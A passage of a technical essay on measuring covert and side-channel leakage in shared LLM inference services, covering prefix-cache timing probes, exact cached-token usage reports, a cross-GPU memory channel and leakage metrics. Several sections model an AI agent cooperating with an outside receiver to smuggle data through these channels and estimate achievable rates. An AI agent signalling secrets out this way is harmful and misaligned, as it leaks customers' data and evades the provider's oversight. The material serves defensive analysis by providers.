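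Real attacks on a prefix cache can come close to one bit per decision. Sun and Xiao tested an attack that infers a cache hit from the requests queued behind the probe, using a vLLM engine that was also serving realistic traffic. At up to half the engine's maximum load, the attacker answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials with a cached text and in 1 of 782 trials without one. An error rate of about 0.13% in each direction corresponds to 0.99 bits per decision.

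At three quarters of the maximum load, the advantage was between 0.66 and 0.98 in three runs. If errors are equally common in both directions, the advantage equals 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Advantages of 0.66 and 0.98 then correspond to error rates of 17% and 1%, and to capacities of 0.34 and 0.92 bits per decision.

### Other customers as a source of noise

Much of the noise on a shared machine comes from its other users, so the capacity depends on what they do. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) shows this with a machine that has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them whenever any user gives a command. Alice sends a 1 by giving an odd number of commands and a 0 by giving an even number, and Bob then reads the state. If the other users' commands add up to an even number with probability *q*, Bob's reading is right with probability *q*, and the capacity is 1 − *h*(*q*)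 bits per reading.

When odd and even totals are equally likely, Bob learns nothing. But if he issues all the other commands himself, or knows how many there were, he can correct for them and receive a full bit each time.

In an inference service, other customers' traffic hides the agent's signal only if Bob neither controls nor observes that traffic, and he may own some of the accounts that produce it. An upper bound that relies on background noise should therefore count only noise that the attackers cannot predict or switch off.

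Millen also connected capacity with noninterference. If Alice does not interfere with Bob, the mutual information between her inputs and his outputs is zero, provided her inputs are independent of everyone else's. The reverse does not hold in the two-state machine, where Alice interferes with what Bob sees but the capacity is zero if the other users' total is equally likely to be odd or even. Noninterference is the safer requirement because it does not depend on how the other users behave.

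### From bits per signal to bits per second

If every signal takes the same time, the capacity per second is the capacity per signal times the number of signals per second. In many channels, though, some signals take longer than others. A dash in Morse code takes longer than a dot, and a miss in a prefix cache takes longer than a hit.

Shannon solved the noiseless case by counting messages. Suppose that the signals take *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*n*</sub> units of time and can follow each other in any order. Every message ends in one of these signals, so the number of different messages that last exactly *t* units is

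*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − *t*<sub>1</sub>) + *N*(*t* − *t*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *N*(*t* − *t*<sub>*n*</sub>)

For large *t*, this number grows like *x*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *x* is the largest real solution of

*x*<sup>−*t*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *x*<sup>−*t*<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + *x*<sup>−*t*<sub>*n*</sub></sup> = 1

and the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> *x* bits per unit of time.

For two signals that take 1 and 2 units, the equation becomes *x*<sup>2</sup> = *x* + 1. The positive solution is 1.618, the golden ratio, and the capacity is 0.694 bits per unit. A sender who used both signals equally often would transmit 1 bit every 1.5 units, or 0.667 bits per unit. To reach capacity, the sender must use the short signal for 62% of the signals sent.

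The same calculation works for the cache, with Addagada's 32.8 milliseconds for a hit and 149.6 for a miss. If Bob sends one probe after another and never misreads a reply, the capacity is 13.1 bits per second, and the agent reaches it by making about 74% of the probes hit. With equal numbers of hits and misses, the rate would be 11.0 bits per second.

With noise, the sender has to balance information against time. Moskowitz and Kang give the capacity as

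*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *E*(*T*)

where *E*(*T*) is the average time per signal. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, study the case where only one of two symbols is noisy and the two outputs take different times. The cache that loses half its entries is a channel of this kind. With Addagada's times, its capacity is about 2.6 bits per second, a fifth of the noiseless figure. A lost entry does damage in two ways, since it turns a 1 into an apparent 0 and a quick reply into a slow one.

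### Request limits and longer answers

These rates assume Bob waits for each reply before sending the next probe. If he sends many at once, the reply time no longer limits him, but the provider's cap on requests still does. If all his accounts together can send *r* requests per second and each reply gives him at most *b* bits, he receives at most *r* × *b* bits per second, whatever code he and the agent use. At 60 requests a minute, if each reply reveals only a hit or a miss, the limit is 1 bit per second. An attack that needs a probe and eight further requests for each decision would yield about 0.11 bits per second.

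The value of *b* can exceed one bit, because a timing probe shows Bob roughly how much of his text matched as well as whether it did. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), a paper on defending against cache probes, puts it at "at most a few bits" for such a probe. The 132 blocks of Alice's contract allow 133 match lengths, from none to all. If Bob could tell them all apart, he would learn 7.1 bits, but the delays for neighboring lengths differ by less than a millisecond. If he can only distinguish delays about 30 milliseconds apart (an invented figure), he has five levels, from a full miss to a full hit, or 2.3 bits.

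A usage report that gives the exact number of cached tokens removes this obstacle. The agent and Bob could agree on a long random text. The agent submits it with one word changed, then Bob submits the original and reads from the report how far the two matched. If the change can be at any of 1,024 positions and each gives a different count, one request carries 10 bits. If the provider rounds the count to blocks of 128 tokens, only eight values remain, and the request carries 3 bits.

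Sun and colleagues found that one relay's route to Grok, xAI's model, reported cached tokens in steps of one. When they changed the 128th, 129th or 130th word of a cached prompt, the route reported 482, 483 or 484 cached tokens, respectively. In a test of eleven Grok versions on one relay, one version reported single-token steps throughout. Four did so only after earlier requests had warmed up the route, and two reported blocks of 128. The other four gave irregular or incomplete results.

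A later attempt to repeat the original measurement failed because too little of the prompt was in the cache, even without a change. An ideal report would therefore allow ten bits per request, but a real pair of customers would lose some of that to unstable routing. Still, a provider that calculates its limit from hits and misses alone could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### A channel between two GPUs

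Request limits do not affect channels that work without requests. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, built such a channel between two customers who each run their own programs on a whole GPU in the same server. The GPUs have separate memories, but both exchange data with the server's main memory through the same memory controller.

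The sender's GPU writes to many different pages of main memory for a fixed time to send a 1, and pauses to send a 0. The receiver's GPU continually reads its own area of main memory, and its reads take longer while the sender is writing. The number of pages matters more than the amount of data. At 4 gigabytes per second, reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the writes covered a large area than when they covered a small one. This is probably because the server has to look up an address for each new page in tables that are also in main memory, and these lookups compete with the receiver's reads.

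The receiver compares the median read time in each window with a threshold learned from a short sequence of known bits. In a first test at 20 bits per second, 512 random bits arrived without error. Later transmissions at three speeds had the error rates below. The capacities follow from 1 − *h*(*p*) if errors are independent and equally common in both directions.

| Bits sent per second | Wrong bits | Capacity per bit sent | Capacity in bits per second |
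|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% to 2% | 0.86 to 0.92 | 17 to 18 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.95 | 48 |
| 100 | about 9% | 0.56 | 56 |

The noisiest setting has the highest capacity. Going from 50 to 100 bits per second reduces the capacity of each bit by about 41% but doubles the number of bits. Song, Cao and colleagues describe the reliable rate as tens of bits per second and consider the fastest setting usable only with an error-correcting code. Such a code would have to add enough redundancy that the 100 bits sent each second carry fewer than 56 bits of message.

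The receiver makes errors at high speed because it gets too few readings per bit. The sender's bursts slow it to about 340 readings per second, which leaves 17 per bit at 20 bits per second and only about three at 100. The error rate was lower at 50 bits per second than at 20, but this is probably chance, since the figure for 50 comes from a single short transmission.

The assumption about the errors is cautious because, for a given share of wrong bits in a random message, any pattern in the errors would help the receiver find them. The true capacity at each speed may therefore be higher. Apart from sampling error, the 56 bits per second are also a lower bound on what the memory controller could carry, because the receiver reduces each window to a 0 or a 1 and discards how clear the reading was, and because a sender could try other speeds or more than two levels.

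Song, Cao and colleagues measured several levels on another machine. With five sizes of memory area, one observation gave 0.86 bits out of a possible 2.32. This is the mutual information for one way of choosing the sizes, not the channel's capacity. The three largest sizes were hard to tell apart, so a sender would do better to use fewer of those three. In separate tests on that machine, the measurements for one small and one large size never overlapped, so one observation would carry a full bit if the two sets of observations are comparable.

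The first transmission had 48% errors because the receiver had not yet learned which level meant a 1. A tester who stopped there would have estimated a capacity of almost zero and wrongly concluded that the two GPUs were well isolated.

An ordinary victim may reveal much less than these rates suggest. Song, Cao and colleagues watched a vLLM server that moved parts of its KV cache to main memory, and in four configurations their receiver could not tell whether the server was active. It wrote in short bursts with long pauses, while a deliberate sender can write for as long as the receiver needs. With some models that wrote to main memory continually, they did detect activity and even the length of answers. The channel also almost disappeared when the two GPUs used different memory controllers. Customers who only send prompts to an API cannot run the receiver's program, so the danger is mainly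 to those who rent GPUs.

### What rate is tolerable

Once a provider knows a channel's capacity, it has to decide whether the capacity is low enough. The best-known thresholds come from *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), usually known as the Orange Book. It classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It described calling a system secure as inappropriate if the system could leak data as fast as a common device normally printed them.

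They considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most environments. Slow channels were often built deep into a system, and removing them could be very expensive or slow the system for everyone. Between these figures they relied partly on detection. Wherever possible, a system should let its administrators audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

The Orange Book calls these rates bandwidths, and Moskowitz and Kang object to the word. In communication theory, bandwidth is the range of frequencies that a signal occupies. Capacity depends on both bandwidth and noise. For a signal of bandwidth *W* and power *P* with random noise of power *N*, Shannon's formula for capacity is *C* = *W* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *P*/*N*).

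By these standards, the bandwidth of the channel between the GPUs is not high, but it is far above the acceptable level. At 60 requests a minute, the cache channel would carry 10 bits per second with an exact usage report, and would be right at the acceptable limit with only hits and misses. However, the thresholds are judgments about 1980s computers that held classified data. Terminal speed is no longer a sensible basis for a threshold, although the argument about cost still applies.

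The thresholds look less reassuring when converted into the time needed to leak something an attacker might want. Sending a 256-bit cryptographic key takes about five seconds at 56 bits per second, a little over four minutes at 1 bit per second, and 43 minutes at one bit every ten seconds, the rate below which the Orange Book does not ask for auditing.

### Why a low capacity does not protect a short message

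Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity alone is the wrong test for short secrets, because it describes what happens over a long time. In their first example, a noiseless channel sends its first bit in 1 tick of a clock, its second in 2 ticks, its third in 4, and so on. After *n* bits the total time is 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

*C* = lim *n* / (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) = 0 as *n* grows

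The first four bits nevertheless arrive perfectly within 15 ticks. The paper's second example is a channel that transmits 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, and its capacity is also zero.

Safeguards on an inference service can produce channels like the second one. If a provider closes Bob's accounts after 300 suspicious probes, the long-run capacity is zero, but he may already have received 300 bits, more than enough for the key. The defense in *Mirage* similarly lets the first probes under a sensitive prefix through unchanged and, after too many different continuations, delays hits so that they look like misses. Yan and Zhang do not claim to hide what the first probes reveal. They set the limit below the number of guesses an attacker would need to extract an unwilling victim's text, but the agent and Bob might never reach it because they can start each of their texts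 differently.

Moskowitz and Kang propose supplementing capacity with a small message criterion, based on the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and the share of it that arrives correctly. An operator would decide which combinations to tolerate and could set stricter limits for more sensitive data.

The third part is harder to set than it looks, because a key with a few wrong bits is almost as dangerous as a perfect one. Suppose the sender in the GPU experiment transmits a 256-bit key at 50 bits per second without error correction. This takes about five seconds, and with 0.5% errors the receiver gets 1.3 bits wrong on average. If the receiver can test whether a key works, he can correct up to two errors by trying at most 32,897 candidates, which would recover the key in 86% of cases.

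*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* later used this objection to distinguish two types of system. Fixed-source systems are compromised as soon as a small, fixed amount of information leaks, while continuous-source systems are compromised only if information leaks at a high enough rate.

How well a limit on the leakage rate protects an inference service's customers depends on what they send. Long documents get some protection. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, each token of Alice's contract takes about 17 bits to encode without compression, so leaking the whole text at 1 bit per second would take ten hours. But even if Alice replaces her 256-bit key every day, the rate would have to stay below 0.003 bits per second to prevent the whole key from leaking in that time, which is more than 300 times lower than the rate the Orange Book accepted.

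## Measuring leakage from a customer who does not cooperate

Usually Alice is not trying to send Bob anything. She has a secret, and he tries to guess it after one or a few observations. She cares about the chance that he guesses right, which the average number of bits leaked can badly misstate.

### Two programs with similar mutual information

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) showed this with two programs that take a secret 256-bit key, with all keys equally likely, and produce an output the attacker sees. The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The last-bits program always outputs the last 33 bits of the key.

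The key completely determines the output of both programs, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the output. For the all-or-nothing program, the output is 1 for seven keys in eight, and every other output has probability 2<sup>−256</sup>. This gives

(7/8) log<sub>2</sub>(8/7) + (1/8) × 256 ≈ 32.2 bits

The last-bits program leaks 33 bits, so by this measure it is slightly worse than the all-or-nothing program. But an attacker would much prefer the all-or-nothing program, because it reveals the entire key one time in eight. The last-bits program leaves 223 bits unknown, and his chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 10<sup>67</sup>.

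*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that an average suits a sender who uses a channel many times, but not an attacker who sees one or a few outputs. On average, seven eighths of the uncertainty about the key remains after the all-or-nothing program runs, but that average combines cases where the attacker has learned almost nothing with cases where he has learned everything.

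Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty into a limit on guessing. If *H* bits of uncertainty remain about a 256-bit key, the attacker's guess is wrong with probability at least (*H* − 1)/256, to a very close approximation. He is therefore right at most 13.0% of the time with the all-or-nothing program and 13.3% with the last-bits program. The true figure for the all-or-nothing program is 12.5%, so no inequality that holds in general can be much stronger. The limit for the last-bits program is correct but too loose to be useful.

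### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's alternative starts from the guess itself. Without an observation, the attacker does best to guess the likeliest secret, and is right with probability

*V*(*X*) = max<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*)

After an observation he picks the likeliest secret given what he saw. Averaged over the possible observations, he is right with probability

*V*(*X*|*Y*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*)

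The min-entropy leakage is log<sub>2</sub> [*V*(*X*|*Y*) / *V*(*X*)]. It measures how many times likelier a correct first guess becomes, and each bit is a doubling. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 253 bits and the last-bits program leaks 33.

This is still a single number, and Smith acknowledged what it leaves out. A program that always outputs all but the last three bits of the key also leaks 253 bits. An attacker with eight guesses would always find the key with this program, but would still fail most of the time with the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, however, he might prefer the all-or-nothing program, because he would know when he had the key and could avoid guessing when he didn't.

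The ranking also depends on how likely each key was beforehand. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) makes this objection to Smith's example. If everyone knows the key is not a multiple of 8, the all-or-nothing program always outputs 1, so it reveals nothing, while the last-bits program still reveals nearly 33 bits.

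The same difficulty arises with a cache. Suppose Alice has sent one of 1,000 equally likely documents, and Bob probes the cache for one of them, the contract, with a 1% error rate in each direction (invented figures). His best guess about whether she sent the contract is "no" both before and after the probe, because even a fast reply raises the probability only from 0.1% to 9%. His success rate stays at 99.9%, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the probe raises his chance of guessing which document she sent from 1 in 1,000 to 1.98 in 1,000, a leakage of 0.99 bits. An operator who measured only the leakage about whether Alice sent the contract would miss this probe, even though it is right 99% of the time.

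### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, remove this dependence by taking the worst case over everything Bob might want to guess. Let *X* be what enters the channel, such as the text Alice sends, and let *U* be any secret connected with it, possibly in a random way. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which observing *Y* can multiply the chance of guessing *U*. The definition covers infinitely many secrets, but the result is simple:

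ℒ(*X*→*Y*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*y*|*x*)

To calculate maximal leakage, one takes the largest probability of each output over all possible inputs, adds these probabilities and takes the logarithm of the sum. The input distribution matters only in determining which inputs are possible.

The proof that no secret can do worse is short. With his best strategy, Bob guesses *U* correctly with probability

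Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*u*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*u*, *x*) *p*(*y*|*x*)

Replacing *p*(*y*|*x*) with its largest value for that output can only increase the sum. This leaves max<sub>*u*</sub> *p*(*u*), the chance of guessing the secret without the observation, multiplied by Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*y*|*x*). The limit is reached when all values of the secret are equally likely and each value fixes the input, as with the 1,000 documents or a randomly chosen key.

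A provider can state the resulting guarantee without knowing its customers' secrets. If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, Bob's chance of guessing anything about Alice's input grows by a factor of at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup>. Issa and colleagues show that the limit stays the same if he gets several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or decides what to guess after seeing the output. They also show that the chance itself can rise by at most 1 − 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which is often the easier figure to interpret. (Estimating ℓ from measurements is another matter, and takes many samples if some inputs are rare.)

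Maximal leakage takes the worst case over secrets but averages over outputs. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) develops a version that measures each output separately. Suppose a fault reveals a customer's yes/no secret to Bob one time in a thousand and reveals nothing otherwise. The maximal leakage is only 0.0014 bits, even though the fault reveals the customer's whole secret when it occurs. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume a designer who tolerates a serious leak if it is rare enough.

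### Advantage, and how the measures are related

Advantage concerns just two cases, and answers how well Bob can tell them apart. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) be the probability of observation *y* when the contract is in the cache and *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) the probability when it is not. Bob's best rule is to answer "cached" whenever *p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) is the larger of the two. His advantage is then the sum of all the positive differences,

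*d* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) − *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), 0)

which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, put it in terms of mistakes: the rates of false alarms and missed hits always add up to at least 1 − *d*. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, Bob is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2.

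For a yes/no secret of this kind, the larger of *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) and *p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) equals *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) plus any amount by which *p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) exceeds it. Over all observations, the *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) terms sum to 1 and the excesses sum to *d*, so the maximal leakage is exactly log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *d*).

Capacity, the most that a cooperating sender could get through per use, is not fixed by *d*, but it has to lie in the range

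1 − *h*((1 − *d*)/2) ≤ *C* ≤ *d*

where *h* is the entropy of a yes/no event, as before. For the lower limit, let the sender use both inputs equally often. Bob's best guess is then wrong with probability (1 − *d*)/2. Anyone who knows his guess and whether it was wrong also knows the input, so the uncertainty that remains is at most *h*((1 − *d*)/2), out of 1 bit at the start. Cuff and Yu prove that this limit is the best possible. A channel reaches it when both kinds of error are equally common and Bob sees only a yes or a no.

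The upper limit comes from splitting each of the two distributions into a part they share and a remainder. The shared part has probability 1 − *d*, and an observation drawn from it gives no information about the input. If Bob were also told which part each observation came from, he could not learn less, yet he would still get nothing with probability 1 − *d* and at most 1 bit with probability *d*. He therefore gets at most *d* bits on average. A channel reaches this limit if it gives him the right answer with probability *d* and a blank otherwise. *Spatially Coupled MacKay-Neal Codes on Symmetric Markov Noise* (2026), a paper on error-correcting codes, uses this argument for the upper limit.

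The table applies these formulas to two values of *d*. Sun and Xiao measured an advantage of about 0.98 for their attack on an engine with realistic traffic, and used 0.1 as the target when they tested random delays as a defense.

| Advantage | Correct guesses at even odds | Capacity in bits | Maximal leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99% | 0.919 to 0.980 | 0.986 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 to 0.100 | 0.138 |

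The choice of measure hardly matters for a strong leak, but for a weak one the possible capacities differ by a factor of 14. At the bottom of the range, every probe is slightly informative and Bob is never certain. At the top, nine probes in ten are useless and the tenth reveals the answer with certainty. Advantage and maximal leakage are the same in both cases. The average number of bits distinguishes them, which is particularly useful if Bob can probe more than once.

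These conversions fail for secrets with more than two values. Cuff and Yu consider a channel, essentially Smith's all-or-nothing program, that reveals its whole input with probability δ and otherwise outputs a blank. With δ = 1/8 and a 256-bit key, Bob can tell any two given keys apart with an advantage of only 0.125, but the capacity is 32 bits and the maximal leakage is 253 bits.

An operator who has bounded the advantage can still limit Bob's chance of guessing a larger secret directly. Sun and Xiao prove such a limit for services that read content only through cache lookups. Suppose the candidate texts differ in a single segment made up of whole cache blocks, and Bob's advantage in detecting any version of that segment is at most ε. If the likeliest candidate has probability μ beforehand, he guesses right with probability at most

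μ + (1 − μ) × 2ε

With 1,000 equally likely candidates and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2.1%, which is low but 21 times his chance without the service.

### A comparison on RSA decryption

Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, asked whether the gaps between these measures matter for a realistic channel. In their scenario, a server decrypts messages with a private RSA key and an eavesdropper times its replies. A simple implementation goes through the key bit by bit and performs one extra multiplication for every 1, so the decryption time reveals how many 1s the key contains.

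They modeled a 1,024-bit key, with all bit strings equally likely and no noise from the machine or the network. As protection, the server tosses *m* coins and adds a delay of one multiplication for each head. They calculated all three measures for different values of *m*. Because all keys are equally likely and the key determines the decryption time, maximal leakage is exactly the factor by which seeing one timing multiplies the eavesdropper's chance of guessing correctly.

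They found that maximal leakage was much larger than mutual information and considerably larger than capacity. Their model is simple enough to work out a few points directly. In the table, the lower figure for capacity comes from a sender who uses every possible number of 1s equally often. The upper figure is the maximal leakage, which capacity cannot exceed.

| Average added delay, in multiplications | Mutual information in bits | Capacity in bits | Maximal leakage in bits |
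|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.05 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 5.6 to 6.4 | 6.37 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 4.0 to 4.7 | 4.73 |

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues measured the running time of the modular exponentiation routine in GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, on an Intel i7 processor. They shortened the key to 16 bits so that they could time every possible key, and used a single randomly chosen ciphertext. The time no longer depended simply on the number of 1s in the key, but the gaps between the leakage measures remained.

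Wu and colleagues conclude that mutual information and capacity understate the risk from side channels. The table supports this conclusion for mutual information. With an average delay of 50 multiplications, the mutual information is 1.75 bits, which would suggest that the eavesdropper's chance of guessing the key grows by a factor of 3.4, but it actually grows by a factor of 82.

The case against capacity is weaker. In this model, capacity is less than 0.8 bits below maximal leakage, and the two are equal when no delay is added. Smith had already proved that they agree whenever the secret is uniformly distributed and fully determines the output. His all-or-nothing program has a capacity of 253 bits, because a cooperating sender would use only multiples of 8. Capacity can fall far short in relative terms when a channel is weak and noisy. For a yes/no secret with an advantage of 0.01 and symmetric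 errors, maximal leakage is about 200 times the capacity, although the attacker's success rate rises only from 50% to 50.5%. Issa and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that capacity counts only messages the receiver can reconstruct reliably, whereas an attacker also benefits from a slightly better guess.

Wu and colleagues' comparison also favors maximal leakage, because it judges each measure by the improvement in an attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try, which is what maximal leakage is defined to capture when the key is uniform. Multiplying that chance by a large factor may pose little danger. Even without any protection, one timing of the 1,024-bit key raises the chance of guessing it from 2<sup>−1024</sup> to about 2<sup>−1014</sup>, which is still too small for anyone to find the key that way.

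The choice of measure can change which defense looks better, which seems to me the more practical result. Wu and colleagues give a small example with four possible durations, where the server may add half a unit of delay on average. The defense with the lowest maximal leakage mostly rounds durations up to a few fixed values. By the formulas above, its maximal leakage is 1.17 bits and its mutual information is 1.04 bits. The defense with the lowest mutual information adds the same average delay but spreads the durations out at random, and the corresponding figures are 1.39 and 0.84 bits.

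### When maximal leakage is too pessimistic

Maximal leakage also covers secrets that nobody wants to protect. Suppose a usage report lets Bob distinguish 1,024 different match lengths, which gives a maximal leakage of 10 bits. If Alice only wants to hide whether her contract concerns a merger, the report can at most double his chance of guessing correctly. If contracts about mergers produce the same match lengths as other contracts, the report does not help him, and Alice gains nothing when the provider spends money reducing the 10 bits.

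In *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024) propose a measure of leakage about one known secret. Like ordinary maximal leakage, it takes the worst case over input distributions, but it fixes what the attacker wants to guess. They point out that ordinary maximal leakage can reach its largest possible value while their measure is zero. However, this can happen only when the secret has a single possible value. If the secret has at least two possible values and the output depends on the input at all, some input distribution makes their measure positive.

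Protecting one known secret can require less distortion. Wang and colleagues tested this on a real table of data, where their method kept the data more useful than a method designed for ordinary maximal leakage did. But somebody has to name the secret correctly. Alice can do that for her merger, but a provider usually doesn't know which part of a customer's prompt is sensitive, and a limit on leakage about mergers would not cover leakage about the client's name.

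## From bits per request to the recovery of a secret

Bob can send hundreds of probes, choose each one after seeing the earlier replies, and analyze all the replies together. A provider that has limited what Bob learns from one request still has to work out how many requests he would need to recover a whole secret. Three standard results from information theory together give a minimum for that number.

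### Adding up what the requests reveal

Let *S* be Alice's secret, *O*<sub>1</sub> to *O*<sub>*k*</sub> what Bob observes from his *k* requests, and *G* his final guess. The first result, the data-processing inequality, is

*I*(*S*;*G*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Bob computes his guess from the observations, so the guess cannot contain more information about the secret than the observations do. The provider therefore does not need to know which statistical methods he uses. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use the inequality in the same way to derive limits that hold for every estimation method.

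The chain rule then splits the total into one term per request:

*I*(*S*;*O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O*<sub>*k*</sub>) = *I*(*S*;*O*<sub>1</sub>) + *I*(*S*;*O*<sub>2</sub>|*O*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *I*(*S*;*O*<sub>*k*</sub>|*O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)

Each term counts only what a request adds to what Bob already knows. If no term can exceed *C* bits, the total is at most *k* × *C*. Bob can use earlier replies to choose better requests, but he still learns at most *C* bits from each one.

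The limit *C* has to hold given everything Bob has seen so far, and measuring requests one at a time does not establish that. Suppose the load on the machine delays all replies at a given moment by the same unpredictable amount, usually far more than a hit saves. Bob then learns almost nothing from a probe for the contract, because he can't distinguish a hit on a busy machine from a miss on a quiet one. He learns nothing about the contract from a request for random text either. But if he sends the two close together, he can subtract one delay from the other and learn nearly a full bit. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the rule excludes such cases by requiring that, once the secret and the current request are fixed, the reply does not depend on earlier requests or replies.

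Köpf and Basin modeled adaptive attacks in a similar way, expressing the attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions. A small *C* makes this uncertainty fall slowly, but it may still reach zero. In *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, Backes and Köpf (2008) found that message blinding, the usual protection of cryptographic hardware against timing attacks, slows leakage but does not stop the attacker from eventually obtaining the complete information.

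### The smallest possible number of requests

The last step is Fano's inequality, here in its general form. If there are *M* possible secrets and Bob's guess is wrong with probability *e*, then

*H*(*S*|*G*) ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log<sub>2</sub>(*M* − 1)

Scarlett and Cevher explain it with two questions. Someone who knows Bob's guess first asks whether it is right, which resolves an uncertainty of *h*(*e*). If the guess is wrong, they then ask which of the other *M* − 1 secrets is the true one, and the answer contains at most log<sub>2</sub>(*M* − 1) bits.

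Bob starts with an uncertainty of *H* bits, and *k* requests lower it by at most *k* × *C*. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang combine these facts into a minimum number of requests for an attack on a prefix cache:

*k* ≥ (*H* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log<sub>2</sub>(*M* − 1)) / *C*

If all 1,048,576 values of a 20-bit secret are equally likely, *H* is 20. If Bob accepts a 10% chance of error, *h*(0.1) is 0.47 and the last term in the numerator is 2.00, so he needs 17.53 bits. That takes at least 18 requests at 1 bit each, or 4 requests at 5 bits each.

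The theorem does not imply that 18 requests are enough. If each reply is an exact yes or no, 18 are too few, because the replies can form only 2<sup>18</sup> different patterns. Bob can name one secret per pattern, so he is right at most a quarter of the time, and he needs 20 requests to do better than half. Maximal leakage gives the same limit directly, because a yes/no reply can at most double the chance of a correct guess, so 18 of them raise it from 2<sup>−20</sup> to at most 2<sup>−2</sup>. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023) uses this measure to bound an attacker's success, and its bound is linear in the number of measurements.

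Two changes in the assumptions can considerably lower the minimum number of requests. One is that Bob may accept an approximate answer. Scarlett and Cevher give a form of Fano's inequality for this case that accounts for the number of acceptable answers. If Bob can tolerate up to two wrong bits in the 20-bit secret, 211 answers are acceptable for each true value, and the minimum at 1 bit per request falls from 18 requests to 11.

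*H* depends on what Bob already knows. The earlier figure of 17 bits per token assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. If the preceding text leaves only eight equally likely next tokens, the figure is 3 bits. A provider that calculates *H* from the length of a secret will therefore overstate the number of requests Bob needs to recover it whenever the secret is easy to predict.

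### Why an attack may need far more

The minimum can also be much too low. With *C* set at 1 bit, it assumes that every probe is as informative as a fair coin toss. A cooperating sender can arrange that, but Bob usually cannot. If he tests one complete candidate for the 20-bit secret, he already knows that it will almost certainly miss, and the reply gives him on average

*h*(2<sup>−20</sup>) ≈ 0.00002 bits

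Bob has to test about 944,000 candidates, not 18, to be right 90% of the time. The gap comes from the value of *C*, not from the theorem. With *C* set to the 0.00002 bits that such a test yields, the theorem gives a minimum of about 857,000, which is close to the number he needs. That smaller value of *C* is valid only if Bob has no better kind of test.

An attacker can often use a prefix cache to confirm part of a secret. Once he has found the first piece, he puts it at the start of his later probes and searches for the next. The table shows how this affects recovery of the 20-bit secret if he can test equal-sized pieces separately and every reply is exact.

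| Pieces | Values per piece | Bits from the first test | Average tests to find the whole secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.011 | 1,025 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.20 | 66 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The secret has 20 bits in every row, but the smallest part that Bob can confirm depends on the engine and on where the secret falls in the prompt. If the engine reuses only whole blocks of 16 tokens, Bob has to confirm everything within a block together. If it matches token by token, he can confirm each token separately. Sun and Xiao list the reported requirements of several published attacks, including SpliceLeak, which needs as few as 63 requests per token.

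Learning how far a probe matched gives Bob less extra information than the reply's capacity suggests. Suppose the secret has four pieces with 32 possible values each, and Bob's probe contains a guess for all four. The reply shows how many leading pieces matched, from zero to four, so it could carry up to 2.3 bits. But his first guess is wrong 31 times out of 32, and then he learns nothing about the other three pieces. On average he learns 0.21 bits, compared with 0.20 from testing the first piece alone.

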